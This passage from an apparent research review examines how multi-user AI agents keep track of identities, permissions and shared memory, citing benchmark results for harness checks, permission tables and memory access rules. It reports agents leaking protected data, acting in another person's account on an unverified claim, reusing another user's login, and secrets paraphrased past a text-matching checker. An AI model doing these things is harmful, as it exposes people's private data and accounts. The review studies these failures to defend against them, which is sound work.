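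The researchers tested the system on two of the three Muses-Bench tasks, access control and instruction following. The table shows each model's scores in the standard setup and then with Harness-MU.

| Model | Privacy | Utility | Accuracy, requests agree | Accuracy, requests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.6 → 100 | 59.7 → 98.9 | 93.2 → 98.2 | 87.0 → 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100 → 100 | 71.5 → 99.2 | 91.4 → 98.1 | 85.1 → 95.8 |
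| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 → 100 | 69.7 → 99.1 | 83.4 → 96.1 | 58.1 → 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 → 100 | 25.7 → 58.9 | 42.2 → 91.2 | 30.9 → 78.1 |

The privacy scores are perfect because the checker removes every reply that the test would count as a leak. Both look for the same protected text in replies to unauthorised people, so a reply that paraphrased the secret or wrote a number in words would pass both.

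Before the checker acted, the four models' privacy scores were 93.2, 99.8, 93.9 and 98.9, almost the same as in the standard setup. So giving each user a separate call, with a plan to refuse unauthorised requests, did little to prevent leaks. Each call involved only one user, so the model could not have confused that user with someone else in the conversation. The protected text must have been in the prompt, unless users had typed it themselves. A stricter design would leave that text out of the prompts for users who aren't allowed to see it.

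The gains in utility are better evidence that the structure helps, because they don't depend on the checker. Three of the models served between 60% and 72% of authorised people without the structure and about 99% with it. GPT-4.1 nano still failed to serve about two in five, even though it had a correct permission record and a plan to grant the request. The checker never blocked a reply to an authorised person, so these failures came from what the model wrote.

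GPT-4.1 nano gained 47 points on conflicting instructions, 6.5 of them from the checker's revisions. The rest came from the plan and the separate calls, which may have helped for reasons other than better binding. In the standard test, a model has to answer everyone in one structured response and scores zero if the format is wrong. Separate replies are easier to write, which probably matters most for a small model.

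In the access-control task with DeepSeek, Harness-MU made an average of 50.6 model calls per scenario instead of 6.1 and used 151,600 tokens instead of 29,800. It was still slightly faster, at 131 seconds against 148, because the Workers ran in parallel and had less to read. The researchers did not test tool use or scheduling. Scheduling would be harder for this design because the assistant has to combine what several people say, and each Worker sees only one person's conversation.

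### Putting the table in the prompt

A simpler option is to give the model a correct table of identities and permissions and rely on the model to apply the rules. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested this on conflicting instructions by adding a verified list of everyone's identity, role and rank, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. A second treatment gave the model only the requests from the highest-ranked people. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

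| Model | Verified list added | Lower-ranked requests removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.8 (−9.7 to −1.8) | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.4 (−0.8 to +7.6) | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.0 (−9.0 to +1.2) | +15.3 (+10.7 to +19.9) |
| Qwen3-30B | +7.3 (+2.1 to +12.5) | −5.2 (−11.1 to +0.7) |

The list clearly helped one model and harmed another. The prompt already gave each person's rank, so the list mostly repeated information and added a procedure to follow. It would help a model that had trouble finding the ranks, but not one that found them and made other mistakes.

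If the software removes lower-ranked requests before the model sees them, the model no longer has to decide whose requests rank higher. The researchers treat this as a diagnostic test rather than a practical safeguard, because the software must be told in advance whose requests should count. Removing the requests greatly helped GPT-4o-mini, so they had caused many of its errors. For Qwen3-30B, the result could mean no effect or a loss of up to 11 points.

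The researchers suggest that removing requests can also remove information the model needs. Suppose Ben asks for a summary of Friday's server failure, and Ana, who outranks him, writes "Keep the summary under 100 words". If the software deletes Ben's message, the model will have the word limit but not the topic.

Missing information probably doesn't explain Qwen3-30B's result, though. The earlier control also left out the lower-ranked requests, showing the model one top-ranked person's request at a time, and the model's accuracy rose by 11 points. The difference may come from handling several top-ranked requests together, or from the format of the prompt.

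### Rules for reading shared memory

An assistant's long-term memory needs similar protection. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with several specialised agents and two lists of permissions. One list specifies which agents each user may use, and the other which data sources each agent may use. Every memory carries a permanent record of who contributed it, which agents produced it, which sources they used and when. Private memories are visible only to the person they came from.

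For a shared memory *m*, the rule depends on the user *u*, the agent *a* that is serving them and the current time *t*. The agent may read the memory only if

agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and sources(m) ⊆ sources(a, t)

Suppose a finance agent can read payroll and an operations agent can read only server logs. Ana may use both agents, but Ben may use only the operations agent. The finance agent answers a question from Ana and stores a shared note based on payroll data. The operations agent cannot read the note for Ben, because he is not allowed to use the agent that wrote it. It cannot read the note for Ana either, because it has no access to payroll.

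The software checks the current permissions each time an agent reads a memory, so revoking access also applies to memories stored earlier. The model does not have to work out who has access from a long history of changes. Even strong models did this unreliably in the experiments on long logs.

Rezazadeh and colleagues tested changing permissions by gradually granting five simulated users access to agents and five scientific collections, then withdrawing it. Users reached only the agents and collections they were allowed to use at the time, and accuracy rose and fell with access. In another test, which used news articles and no access restrictions, sharing memories reduced calls to the data sources by up to 61%. Neither test measured how often the system credited one person's information to another.

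A language model also rewrites each memory before storing it, for example to remove names. The researchers acknowledge that the model can still breach the policy. If it left Ana's salary in a shared note, the rule would let every user who met the two conditions read that note.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which one user's search returned another user's memories. A system could prevent this by dividing the memory store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result. *AIM* (2026) builds the restriction into the search index, so a search for one user cannot return memories classified as private to another.

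Ordinary software can also fail to use an owner label. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, part of the documentation for a memory product, warns that storing a user identifier with a memory doesn't automatically restrict who can read it. One of the product's search functions accepts a session identifier but doesn't filter results by it. A developer who assumed it did could label every entry with the correct owner and still show people each other's data.

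### What a correct table leaves to the model

Suppose Chloe writes, "Ana talked to Grace about her budget. Please raise it by 10%." The assistant has to decide whether "her" means Ana or Grace. Chloe is allowed to change both budgets, so a permission check would accept either choice.

A permission check catches a mix-up only if the wrong choice is forbidden. Suppose Chloe may change six of ten budgets and asks the assistant to change one of those six. If the assistant picks the wrong budget, the check would block four of the nine possible wrong choices and allow the other five. If Chloe could change all ten, it would block none. The check therefore protects least against mix-ups when the assistant is working for the people with the most authority.

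The assistant also has to enter the right account when it uses a tool, though software can sometimes do this instead. In a memory system designed by Hu and colleagues, the agent writes the search query but the software determines whose preferences are searched, so the agent cannot look up the wrong person. A harness could fill in the sender's identity in other tool calls in the same way. But if Ana asks the assistant to reimburse Ben, the harness can fill in only Ana's identity, and the model still has to enter Ben's account.

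Agents rarely notice when they have the wrong account. So and colleagues studied a set of runs in which agents had logged in as another user. They found that DeepSeek looked at the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 5 of 116. Correct owner names did not protect against false claims either. When the prompt contained an unverified claim pointing to another named person's account, DeepSeek acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 8 of 10. Without the claim, neither model did so in any run.

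Permission systems also don't record most goals and preferences. Ben may be allowed to see that Ana prefers PDFs but want spreadsheets himself. Access can cause harm that nobody thought to write a rule against. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that learns one scientist's preferred methods and stores them in a guide for the whole research group. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the assistant may use the guide and reveal the scientist's unpublished plans.

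### Could better models replace the software?

Much of this software might become unnecessary, since a sufficiently capable model could avoid mixing up people and permissions by itself. Some results support this. Harness-MU improved GPT-4.1 nano's score on conflicting instructions by 47 points but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only 10. When requests agreed, its checker asked for revisions in 67% of GPT-4.1 nano's scenarios and 27% of DeepSeek's.

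The login experiments also suggest progress. When a memory described an earlier login without saying whose it was, Claude Sonnet 5 used the other person's login in 20 of 35 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 each did so at most once.

But the same three models used the other person's login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs when the memory presented it as the user's own. The main clue was a username that didn't match the requester's name. A better model might catch that mismatch more often, but if the username were a phone number, even a perfect model might be unable to tell whose login it was. The system that writes the memory therefore has to record whose login it is.

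Newer models are not always better at serving the right people. In Muses-Bench, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol all served between 58 and 61% of authorised users. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of memories shared by several people, tested a range of models and memory designs and found a consistent tension between being useful, controlling access and forgetting deleted information.

Small error rates also add up. The privacy scores in Muses-Bench imply that if 100 unauthorised people tried independently, at least one would get past GLM-5.3 about 85% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 10% of the time. Those tests include deliberate pressure, so ordinary office use should produce fewer leaks. But an organisation that cannot accept any leak of its payroll still has reason to keep a check outside the model.

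A stronger model may not need Harness-MU's separate Workers, which account for nearly all of its extra cost. There is more reason to keep the permission records and the final check, because neither requires model calls and the final check produced nearly all of the improvement in privacy. A useful next experiment would combine only these two parts with a single strong model that serves everyone in one conversation.
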